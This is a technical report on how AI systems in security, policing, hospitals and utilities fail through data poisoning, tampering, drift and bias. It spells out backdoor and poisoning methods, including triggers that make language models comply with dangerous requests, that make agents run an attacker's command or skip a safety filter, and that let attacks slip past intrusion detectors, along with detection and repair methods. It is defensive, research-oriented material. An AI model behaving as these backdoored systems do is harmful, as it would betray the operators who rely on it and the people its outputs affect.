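# Data Poisoning, Model Tampering, Drift and Bias in the AI of Security and Critical Services: Detection and Correction

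## The parts of an AI system in service and where each can fail

Machine-learning models are programs that learn their behaviour from examples rather than following rules a person wrote. Police forces, hospitals, power and water companies and network security teams use them mostly to pick out the few cases that need attention. A model can go wrong because someone corrupted the examples (data poisoning), someone altered the model or its files afterwards (tampering), conditions no longer match the examples (drift), or the model errs more often, or in a different way, for some groups of people than for others (bias). Often a supplier built the system and another organisation, the operator, runs it, and each holds different parts of the system where these faults can arise.

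### What the models do

In network defence, models sort alerts. A large company's security software raises more alerts in a day than its analysts can read, so a model estimates which alerts point to a real attack.

Police use models to compare faces. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes the steps in a 2026 briefing. Software finds a face in a camera image, turns its features into a numerical template and compares that with the templates of people on a watchlist, giving each comparison a similarity score. Some live systems ignore scores below 0.6. When a score meets that threshold, the system alerts officers near the camera, who decide what to do.

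A hospital may use a model to monitor patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model takes pulse, temperature and blood results from the patient's electronic record and warns a nurse or doctor when the estimated risk passes a set level. AI can also be used in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. The American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, give the example of a model that predicts a generator's failure 30 days ahead from its sensor readings and maintenance records.

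These jobs have little in common except that in each one the system takes in data, computes a score and compares it with a threshold to produce a result that a person or a machine acts on. A score above the threshold leads to an alert, a match or an action.

### One system from end to end

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes in unusual detail how a Microsoft system, in service since April 2024, grades security incidents for thousands of customers.

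The chain starts with data collection. Each alert from a customer's security products becomes a row in a table, with columns for organisation, detection rule, product, category and severity, plus 67 numerical columns that Microsoft devised with its security researchers. Related alerts form an incident.

The customers' analysts then supply the label, the correct answer attached to an example. They grade each incident as a true positive (a real threat), a false positive, or a benign positive (activity worth knowing about but not malicious). Across 12 sampled regions, these made up 19%, 35% and 46% of the grades respectively. The labels are judgements, and analysts differ. In one region, 81.1% of the model's mistakes involved the benign-positive grade, which Freitas and Gharib attribute mainly to security teams having no standard definition of it. *REFINE* (2026), which describes another alert-sorting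 system, takes its labels from analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss, and accepts that two analysts may legitimately label the same alert differently. It also assumes that nobody manipulates the labels, which would be data poisoning.

The next step is training. Once a week, Microsoft's software fits a random forest, a collection of a few hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the columns to predict a grade, and the trees' predictions are combined by vote. Training chooses the tests and cut-off values that best reproduce the analysts' grades and saves them in a file. For a neural network, the kind of model used in face recognition and chatbots, the file holds millions or billions of numbers called weights. Nobody wrote these numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing about what the model will do by reading them.

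Before storing a new model, Microsoft compares it with earlier ones. It accepts a drop of a few percentage points because new products and detection rules make the results fluctuate. This tolerance is sensible, but a fault that lowers the results by less than that can also pass. Microsoft stores two files with the model, one that converts categories into numbers and one that compresses tens of thousands of columns into about 40. Live data pass through both before reaching the model, so anyone who altered either file could change the grades without touching the model.

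In service, the software picks up new alerts every 15 minutes and grades the incidents they belong to. The analyst, who makes the decision, sees only the grades that clear a threshold. Microsoft sets this threshold so that about 90% of the grades shown are right, which leaves 59% of incidents without a recommendation.

That decision can become a label for a later week's training. An analyst who accepts a mistaken recommendation may therefore create a label that trains a later model to repeat the mistake. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a system with a shorter cycle, in which analysts add or correct labels in a stored collection and the software tests the current models against it once a day. If accuracy falls below 90%, the software trains new models on the collection and puts them into service. Anyone who can edit the collection therefore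 controls both what the next model learns and what the daily test counts as correct. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies advise developers to protect new data and user feedback to the same standard as the original training data.

Microsoft, the supplier, trains and stores the model, while its customers, the operators, provide the alerts and labels. A customer who notices odd grades cannot inspect the model, and Microsoft cannot see why a customer's analyst dismissed an incident.

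### False alarms, missed attacks and rare events

Take a network intrusion detector that sees 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are attacks. The share of real cases, here 1 in 10,000, is the base rate. The detector catches 99% of attacks. It also flags 0.1% of harmless events, and that share is its false positive rate. A day's work then looks like this:

| | Attacks | Harmless events | Total |
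|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | about 1,000 | about 1,100 |
| No alert | 1 | about 998,900 | about 998,900 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The 1,000 or so alerts on harmless events are false positives, and the one attack that slips through is a false negative. Only 99 of roughly 1,100 alerts are real, about 9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer from the rates alone:

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{0.0001\times 0.99}{0.0001\times 0.99+0.9999\times 0.001}\approx 0.09$$

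Most people greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm from a 99% accurate detector is a real attack, because they forget how rare attacks are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought this argument to network defence and illustrated it with a medical test. If a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

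Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate, not the detection rate, limits what an intrusion detector can do. With the numbers above, if the detector caught every attack instead of 99%, the share of alerts that were real would still be about 9%. If it flagged a tenth as many harmless events, the share would rise to 50%. Axelsson also expected that a security officer who met mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, including real ones.

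*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, counted network alerts at a working security centre, and the results look worse than the example. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how security teams narrow their detection rules, gives the figures as 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to thirteen a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 27% were attacks that failed, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a business reason, so most of the remaining alerts were not detector errors. The number of alarms counted as false therefore depends partly on which events the operator wants reported.

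A system can still work at a low base rate if its false positive rate is low enough. According to POST, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition in 2024–25 were true, and the false positive rate was 0.0003%, about 300 times lower than the detector's. These figures cover only alerts and do not measure how many wanted people passed the cameras unrecognised.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the operator raises it until the false positive rate falls to 0.01% and the detector catches only 90% of attacks, analysts get about 190 alerts a day instead of 1,100, and nearly half are real, but the detector misses ten attacks a day instead of one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed attack does and how many alerts the staff can investigate properly.

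A threshold can also become outdated. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at the security company CrowdStrike to judge whether a detection is malicious. Analysts there were comfortable with software closing detections unaided if 98% of those it closed were harmless. The team found the threshold that met this standard on two weeks of recorded data and applied it to the following week. Only 90.8% of the detections closed that week were harmless, so the share that were real threats had risen from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 11. A simpler model that gave its verdict without written reasoning lost only 0.6 percentage points, but it could close just 22% of the harmless detections, compared with 65% for the reasoning model. The test used stored data, and some of the drop may come from the team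 having tuned the model on the same two weeks.

Average accuracy, the share of all events that a model gets right, hides nearly all of this. The intrusion detector scores 99.9%, but a program that never raised an alert would score 99.99%.

### Where the four faults sit on the chain

An attacker who strikes during training may control part of the data, the labels, the model's parameters (its weights) or the training code, according to the taxonomy of attacks that the US standards institute NIST (2025) maintains. Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It enters at collection or labelling, and it gets another chance at every retraining. Tampering comes after training and changes the model, or the files, settings and stored data it relies on. An attacker who quietly raises the intrusion detector's threshold has tampered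 with it and left every weight intact. (Security guidance often uses "model poisoning" for malicious changes to the model itself.)

Poisoning and tampering can both plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a word, pattern or circumstance. Without the trigger, the model performs normally, as ASD's ACSC (2025) notes in guidance on AI supply chains. If ten of the detector's 100 daily attacks carried a trigger and it let all ten through, its accuracy would fall by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

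Drift occurs in the live input, or in the relation between the input and the right answer. The model file does not change. The NSA guidance gives the example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres.

Bias can enter an AI system at several points. The collected data may include few examples of some group, or the people who label it may treat groups differently. A single threshold can also produce unequal errors. For example, POST reports that in 2025 tests of an algorithm police use to search stored images, faces of Black and Asian people produced more false positives. All of this can happen without an attacker, so ASD's ACSC lists biased data as a risk but not as an intentional attack.

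| Fault | Is there an adversary? | What changes? | Does average accuracy fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Yes | Training data or labels, and through them the model | If the aim is general damage; hardly at all with a backdoor |
| Tampering | Yes | The trained model, or its files, settings or stored data | If the aim is general damage; hardly at all with a backdoor |
| Drift | No | Live inputs, or how they relate to the right answer | Yes, though often slowly |
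| Bias | Not necessarily | Perhaps nothing; it can be there from the first day | Not necessarily; a good average can cover a badly served group |

An attacker can also craft a live input to fool the model, which NIST calls evasion. Unlike the four faults, evasion can work even when nothing is wrong with the system itself.

One of these faults can cause another. ASD's ACSC lists bias as a possible effect of poisoned data, so an unequal error rate may be deliberate or an accident of how the data was collected. Correcting drift can also introduce poisoned data. Suppose the intrusion detector's operator merges with another company, and the new staff's habits set off many false positives. The operator retrains the model on last month's traffic, which is the right response to the drift. But if an intruder was active that month and overworked analysts dismissed the alerts, the new model learns to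 classify the intruder's behaviour as harmless and will miss the attack.

Operators have four remedies. They can suspend the model, which means switching it off and running the service on its fallback, a manual procedure or simpler automation. They can roll the system back to an earlier version, preferably a known-good version, meaning a stored copy of the whole system that the operator has reason to trust. They can retrain the model on corrected or more recent data. Finally, they can replace it with a different model, which may still share a supplier, a data source or a set of labels with the old one.

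## Poisoned training data

Retraining or replacing a faulty model helps only if the new training data is sound. Suppliers and operators get most of that data from other people, some of whom may want the model to fail.

### How bad data gets in

The public web is the most open source of training data. Suppliers build language models, the kind behind chatbots, in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of web pages. In post-training, the supplier uses a much smaller set of chosen examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Nobody can read the whole pretraining collection, so suppliers rely on automatic filters.

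Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a stranger's text in a public comment section would get past those filters. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. Working on stored copies rather than live sites, they swapped real comments for test text. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the test comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for layout, language and quality. Multiplying the three shares gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data:

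$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

A chance of 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large open training collection, which is 0.067%. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they did not work for poisoning because their main content never appears in the extracted text.

Attackers can also poison training data through shared datasets. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) compares public data and code to a well that developers draw on to save time and money. Poisoning a popular dataset can affect every model trained on it. Sellers of data may not know who labelled it. Some image datasets contain web addresses instead of images, so an image can change after the dataset's makers have checked it.

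Operators also produce training data themselves. When someone presses "report spam", or an analyst at one of Microsoft's customers grades an incident, their judgment becomes a label, and a hostile user's label may count as much as an honest user's. Attackers can also influence sensor records and network logs without access to the training database. An intruder moving around a network, or someone interfering with a pressure sensor at a water works, generates records that go into later training data.

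Many systems train on their own past outputs, so a mistake that no analyst corrects can become a label in the next training set.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want general damage, such as a spam filter that blocks so much real mail that people switch it off. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this kind of damage in language models by perplexity, a number that rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. If $\epsilon$ is the corrupted share of the training text, the damage is

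$$\Delta(\epsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1$$

where $P$ is the perplexity on clean text. How fast $\Delta$ grows with $\epsilon$ depends on the size of the model and on how long it has trained. General damage is the easiest kind to notice, because average accuracy falls.

An attacker may instead want one targeted error, such as a face recognition system that never matches a particular person or a malware scanner that labels a particular file safe. The input needs no special mark, and the system's other results look normal.

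A backdoor is more flexible because it works on any input that carries the trigger. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists triggers including words, whole sentences, writing styles and visual patterns too faint to see. Poisoning can also compromise confidentiality. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, cite work in which poisoned models leaked more about whether a given record was in their training data. In a hospital's case, this could reveal who its patients were.

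The simplest poison is a flipped label, for instance an attack marked as harmless. A careful reviewer who compares the record with its label may catch it. Correctly labelled poison is harder to find. In *Poison Frogs*, Shafahi and colleagues (2018) altered training images so slightly that a person would still give them the same labels, so a label check would not expose them. Inside the neural network, however, the representation of each altered image was close to that of a different image, the target. When the network learned to classify the altered image correctly, it also learned to misclassify the target. The attack needed only one such image when developers retrained just the last part of an existing network, and about 50 when they trained all of it.

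All of these attacks fit one formula, a two-level optimisation problem. Let $C$ be the clean data, $P$ the poison and $\mathcal{B}$ the range of poison that the attacker is able to insert. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the output of a model with weights $\theta$ for the input $x$, and let $L$ measure how far that output is from the label $y$. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{B}}\;A\big(\theta^{*}(P)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad\theta^{*}(P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in C\cup P}L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

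The supplier chooses the weights that best fit all the data, and the attacker chooses the poison so that those weights also serve the attacker's aim, expressed by the function $A$. For general damage, $A$ is the average error on ordinary inputs. For a targeted error, it is the chance of the wrong answer on one input. For a backdoor, it is the success rate on inputs with the trigger, minus a penalty for any change on inputs without it.

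The right-hand side is ordinary training, so inspecting the training code reveals nothing wrong. Attackers can rarely solve the whole problem because they do not know $C$ and lack the computing power to train a large model for every candidate $P$, so they use approximations. Defenders have the most direct control over $\mathcal{B}$, which depends on how many records any one source can add and who reviews them beforehand.

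### How much poison a language model needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tests whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned documents. Researchers used to state the required amount as a percentage, which made large models look fairly safe because even 0.1% of their training data is more text than an outsider could practically plant.

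The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every run three times, which produced 72 models. They used a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

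The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as visibly broken text. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not protect it.

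The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in smaller experiments, including one in which the team taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. There the team used a more harmful backdoor, which made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved the same way.

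The 250-document result has limits. Gibberish is easy to measure but would be of little use to most attackers. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoor survives post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also put the documents directly into the training data, bypassing any filter. This matters because some suppliers now have another model rewrite web text before training, which Graf and colleagues found removes gibberish-style poison but leaves about two-thirds of planted false claims.

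Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested a backdoor designed to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine. They trained models to operate a computer by issuing commands, poisoning only the pretraining data and keeping post-training clean. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. When the trigger was an unusual string that an attacker would have to plant, it did so on 10.5%. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. On general ability tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so an ordinary evaluation would have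 raised no suspicion.

Those rates come from poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, roughly 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. At 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the amount of poisoned text is close to theirs, and the backdoor in the largest model still worked some of the time. So harmful behaviour can survive clean post-training, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough for it to do so reliably.

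Poisoning had more effect on larger models in one study and less in another. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate with the ordinary-text trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues planted a plain preference, such as for Boeing over Airbus, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the larger ones less than 15%. The kind of poison may explain the difference. Post-training gives a model many examples of balanced answers to ordinary questions but none with the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor.

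Neither of these later studies tested models above 4 billion parameters. For the much larger models that suppliers now sell, the claim that a few hundred documents are enough is only an extrapolation from 13 billion parameters. The extrapolation is reasonable because the results barely changed across a twentyfold range of model sizes.

### Medical falsehoods

Poisoned data can be dangerous in a hospital even without a trigger. *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Alber et al., 2025, Nature Medicine) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text. The researchers replaced small parts of it with false medical articles written by a language model, then trained new models on the altered text. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, which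 cost five dollars to generate, and harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%.

This rise is modest, and much less dramatic than a backdoor that works nearly every time, but it affects ordinary questions from ordinary users. The poisoned models also scored as well as clean ones on standard sets of medical exam questions, so a hospital that chose a model by its exam scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

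As a safeguard, the team screened the models' output rather than their training data. They used a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relations between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. The screen splits an answer into claims about such relations, looks each one up and flags those that the graph does not support. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of flags that were right, was 85.7%. Given both figures, about one flag in five was wrong.

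The screen requires no knowledge of how the falsehood got into the model. However, it can check only what the graph covers, and it will flag a correct new treatment as an error until someone updates the graph. If harmful answers are much rarer in service than in the test, most of the flags will be false, for the same base-rate reason that applies to intrusion detectors.

### A backdoor in an intrusion detector

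Very little poisoned data can compromise intrusion detectors as well as language models. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) studies a detector that uses flow records, each of which summarises one network connection in about 80 numbers, or features, such as its duration, its packet rate and the gaps between packets. The researchers trained a neural network on a public dataset from 2018 and poisoned a tiny part of it so that attacks with a certain value in one feature would pass as harmless.

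The detector's accuracy on clean data did not suffer; in tests with two poisoned features it stayed at about 97%. Features that record timing made the strongest triggers. For password-guessing attacks, the team measured how many attacks with the trigger got through, before and after a repair:

| Share of training data poisoned | Got through before repair | Got through after repair |
|---|---|---|
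| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

Spelter and colleagues say that poisoning 0.001% of the training data is enough to create a highly effective backdoor. This was true for some features, but in this table that amount let through only slightly more than a quarter of the attacks, and a reliable backdoor required five times as much. Both amounts are still tiny. The full dataset has about 16 million records, so if the team trained on 80% of them, 0.001% is about 130 records.

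Their diagnosis starts with a test that an operator can run on any detector, which measures how far one feature must change before the detector calls an attack harmless. If a small change is enough, the detector may be poisoned, but clean detectors are also very sensitive to some features. The team therefore trained a second model of the same design to copy the first one's behaviour on a small set of trusted data, and ran the same test on both. A feature that is much easier to exploit in the suspect model than in the copy is a likely trigger.

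Connection duration scored 1.07 when it was the trigger, and the next feature scored 0.67. When a different timing feature was the trigger, it scored 0.89 and ranked second, behind an untouched feature at 0.91. The method therefore gives an analyst a short list of suspect features, and someone still has to work out which one is the trigger. It also requires some data that is certainly clean, which an operator may not have if an intruder has been in its systems for a long time.

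The team proposed two repairs. The first is to delete the suspicious records and retrain, but they did not measure how well this works. The second is to switch off the artificial neurons that react most to the trigger and then train briefly on clean data. The last column of the table shows the results of this second repair, which worked well except at 0.005%, where about a quarter of the attacks still got through. The team did not establish why, and an operator would not know in advance which row of the table applied. The study also used only one dataset and one type of model.

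### Slow poisoning of detectors that keep retraining

The experiments so far poisoned the data once. A detector that retrains every day or week gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the data, and each change can be small.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson et al., 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from each user's mail which words suggest spam. The attacker sends spam containing many words that also occur in normal messages. The user correctly marks it as spam, and at the next retraining the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter block so much real mail that it became useless. A more focused version of the attack stopped one particular expected message from arriving.

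Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, applied the idea to network traffic. Their detector learned the normal pattern of traffic on a large backbone network and raised an alarm when new traffic deviated from it. An attacker who planned to flood the network later could first add a little extra traffic, then slightly more in each training period, until the detector accepted large swings as normal. The researchers called this a boiling-frog attack. Adding moderate amounts of traffic substantially improved the attacker's chance of evading detection. As a defence, the researchers proposed statistics that give extreme values less influence on what the detector learns.

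An attacker can avoid detection by poisoning data in small steps. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when traffic is more than 10% above last week's level, and an attacker adds 5% every week. The alarm never goes off, yet after 15 weeks traffic has more than doubled, since $1.05^{15}\approx 2.08$. A detector that compared traffic with the level before the attack would have raised an alarm in the second week, when traffic was just over the limit at $1.05^2 = 1.1025$ times that level. An operator can therefore catch slow poisoning by keeping an old reference for comparison, but ordinary business growth will set off the same alarm.

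Current systems still retrain often; Microsoft's alert-grading model, for example, retrains weekly. The web-attack detector that trains and tests itself on the same analysts' labels is especially exposed to poisoning because a slow change in the labels would alter its training and test data together, and the measured accuracy might never drop.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

The clearest case of data poisoning in a deployed security system involves Gmail's spam filter. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research against online abuse, reported in *Attacks Against Machine Learning* (2018) that spammers regularly tried to mislead the filter with flipped labels, by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

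MITRE, an American research organisation that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI, describes a 2020 case in which someone uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that security companies use to share suspicious files. Security products began to classify the copies as that ransomware, although most of the copies would not run. Nobody has established who uploaded them or why.

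Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, concludes that poisoning is no longer hypothetical and cites four cases. One is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it to post abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Two others are research demonstrations that show an attack is feasible. In 2023, a team showed that outsiders could change material in Wikipedia and in LAION, a large image dataset, before model builders collected it. In 2018, researchers corrupted the data behind a model that suggests doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, but no patient received a wrong dose.

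The remaining case is the Pravda network, a group of Russia-linked websites that has placed manipulated content where AI systems may pick it up, including in several language editions of Wikipedia. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes another Russian operation, Storm-1516, in which a fake witness, often in an AI-generated video, starts a story that nobody can verify. Such stories stay online, where future AI systems may pick them up. Both operations have planted false material, but its effect on training is much less certain, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a planted article without having trained on it. Blocking the site solves that problem, but it does not remove material that a model has already learned.

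None of these cases involves a hidden backdoor in a model that a hospital, police force or utility was using. This is only weak evidence that such backdoors do not exist, because a working backdoor leaves average accuracy intact and the attacker has every reason to keep it secret.

### Corrupting data as a military strategy

Armed forces have stronger motives to poison data than spammers do, and more patience. In their Lawfare article *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that as militaries come to depend on AI to analyze large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy in itself. They add that this could have profound consequences for civilian uses of data.

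They first cite how widely these systems have spread. The US military uses the Maven Smart System for many tasks, including targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran. Russia, China and Israel are adopting systems that support decisions in areas from logistics to cyber operations, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. Opponents have a reason to interfere with the data each of these systems relies on.

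The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from a centre at the West Point military academy, urges the United States to secretly poison the training data of its adversaries' military AI, under the law that governs covert action. The post also warns that the United States must expect similar attacks on its own surveillance, targeting and logistics models. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think-tank memo on how AI that advises commanders can fail, lists misidentified targets and unintended escalation among the possible results, even when a human formally makes the decision.

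Civilian data can itself be the target, as Ristolainen and Siukonen of the Finnish Defence Research Agency argue in *Digital State Erasure*. They use that term for the deliberate destruction, manipulation or exploitation of a country's critical data to undermine its ability to govern. Civilian models can also be harmed by accident, because a hospital's supplier and an army's supplier may train on the same public sources. Hershkovitz points out that poisoning, unlike propaganda, does not have to persuade anyone, as the people it affects may never see the planted material. It can also lie dormant until a crisis.

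This evidence establishes a motive and, from the laboratory work, a plausible method, but not that any military has poisoned another's training data. There are also practical obstacles. Much military training data is secret, so an attacker would have to work through a supplier or an insider, or manipulate the scenes that the other side's sensors record. Much of what a targeting system uses is also live intelligence. Feeding false reports into it is a familiar form of deception, and becomes data poisoning only if someone later trains a model on those reports.

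## Tampering with a model after training

A poisoner has to reach the training data and then wait for the next training run. Someone who tampers changes the finished model, or something it relies on. This usually takes more access, such as an administrator's password, but it works at once and can be as precise as editing one number. The main places to do it are these:

| What changes | Who can change it | What shows from outside | Main control |
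|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Anyone who can write to the place where the model is stored | Often nothing; a crude change lowers accuracy | Hash and signature checks before loading |
| Automatic updates | Anyone who controls the update's data, its settings or the account that releases it | A new version that may behave oddly only at a trigger | Checks on each update's origin and size |
| Code that runs on loading | Whoever published the model the operator downloads | Unexpected programs or network connections; the model may work normally | File formats that hold only weights; restricted loaders |
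| System prompt and settings | Staff, or an intruder with their access | A sudden change in answers, or in the number of alerts | A second person's approval; a log of changes |
| Documents and memory | Anyone whose text the system stores | Wrong answers on certain subjects | Limits on who can write; a log of entries |
| Memory chips | Someone running programs on the same processor | Collapsing accuracy, crashes, rising error counts | Error correction; no sharing with strangers |

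### The weights file

A stored model is one file or a few files, and anyone with permission to write to them can replace them, including an administrator or an intruder with an administrator's password. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who steals the credentials for a company's model registry, the internal store from which its systems fetch models. The attacker uploads a backdoored model under the label "latest". At the next restart, the company's system fetches that model and puts it into service, and nobody notices a difference in ordinary use.

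The registry's log should show an upload from an unusual account, and the new file will differ from the old one. Cryptographic hashes and signatures let an operator detect that difference without understanding anything about the weights:

1. The supplier runs the finished file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, while changing one bit of one weight gives a completely different one.
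2. The supplier signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds. The resulting signature travels with the file.
3. The operator computes the hash of the file that arrived.
4. The operator tests the signature against that hash, using the supplier's public key, which anyone may have.

If $F$ is the file the supplier released and $F'$ the one the operator received, then

$$s=\text{Sign}\big(k_{\text{private}},\,H(F)\big)\qquad\text{and the operator computes}\qquad\text{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},\,H(F'),\,s\big)$$

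A signature check succeeds only if the model file is identical to the signed file and the signer held the private key. An operator can instead compare the file's hash with one the supplier published, but an attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash next to it. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking both the hash and the signature immediately before the model starts, since a file can change after the download.

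A valid signature shows who released a file, but it doesn't prove that the file was safe when they signed it. If someone planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the supplier signs a model that already contains it, and finding the backdoor requires testing the model itself. Someone who steals the supplier's private key can sign any file as the supplier. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker can substitute it for the current one unless the operator also checks the version. A signature covers only the files included in the hash. Signing only Microsoft's alert-grading model, for example, would not protect the two conversion files stored with it.

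These checks also don't cover changes made after the model is loaded. An intruder with full control of the server can edit the copy in working memory while the file on disk stays intact. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for programs that attach to the running model and for changes to the setting that specifies which model file the server loads.

Many operators have no model file to check, because they send their data over the internet to a model running on the supplier's computers. They depend on the supplier's controls. About all they can do themselves is send the same test inputs regularly and see whether the answers change.

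### Automatic updates

Some suppliers automatically fine-tune their models on fresh data. Each update changes the weights, so a new hash is not evidence of tampering. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an attacker gets into a data source used for fine-tuning and adds examples that reward an AI agent for skipping its safety filter when certain keywords appear. The software trains on them and deploys the new version without anyone reviewing the changes. This is data poisoning that reaches the deployed model quickly, and the attacker doesn't need permission to modify the model.

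The paper proposes two groups of checks. One concerns origin: who submitted the update, whether the signature on the new weights is valid, and whether the training job used approved settings. The other concerns size. If $w_i$ is a weight before the update and $w_i'$ the same weight after it, the $L_2$ norm of the change is

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i'-w_i)^2}$$

An unusually large norm suggests that the update did more than a routine one would. A change concentrated in one part of the model suggests the same, but the norm alone does not reveal it. For example, changing a million weights by 0.001 each and changing a hundred weights by 0.1 each both give a norm of 1, though the second looks much more like someone editing a particular behaviour.

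In the example, the update would probably pass all the origin checks, because the company's own software submitted it with its usual settings. That leaves only the size check to catch it. *LLM-enabled Applications*, a position paper, argues for such monitoring but doesn't measure how many malicious updates it would catch. As with slow poisoning, an attacker who knows the limit can spread the change over several small updates, so the company should also compare each version with an old trusted one.

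### Files that run code when they load

Operators often download models from public collections, the largest of which, Hugging Face, hosts well over a million. Many of the files use pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and these can call almost any function on the computer, including one that runs system commands. An attacker can therefore put code in the file that runs while the model is loading, before it produces any output.

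*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in 44.9% of them. Safer formats have existed for years. SafeTensors, for example, stores only the weights and no executable code. But repositories that offered only pickle models still received more than 400 million downloads a month.

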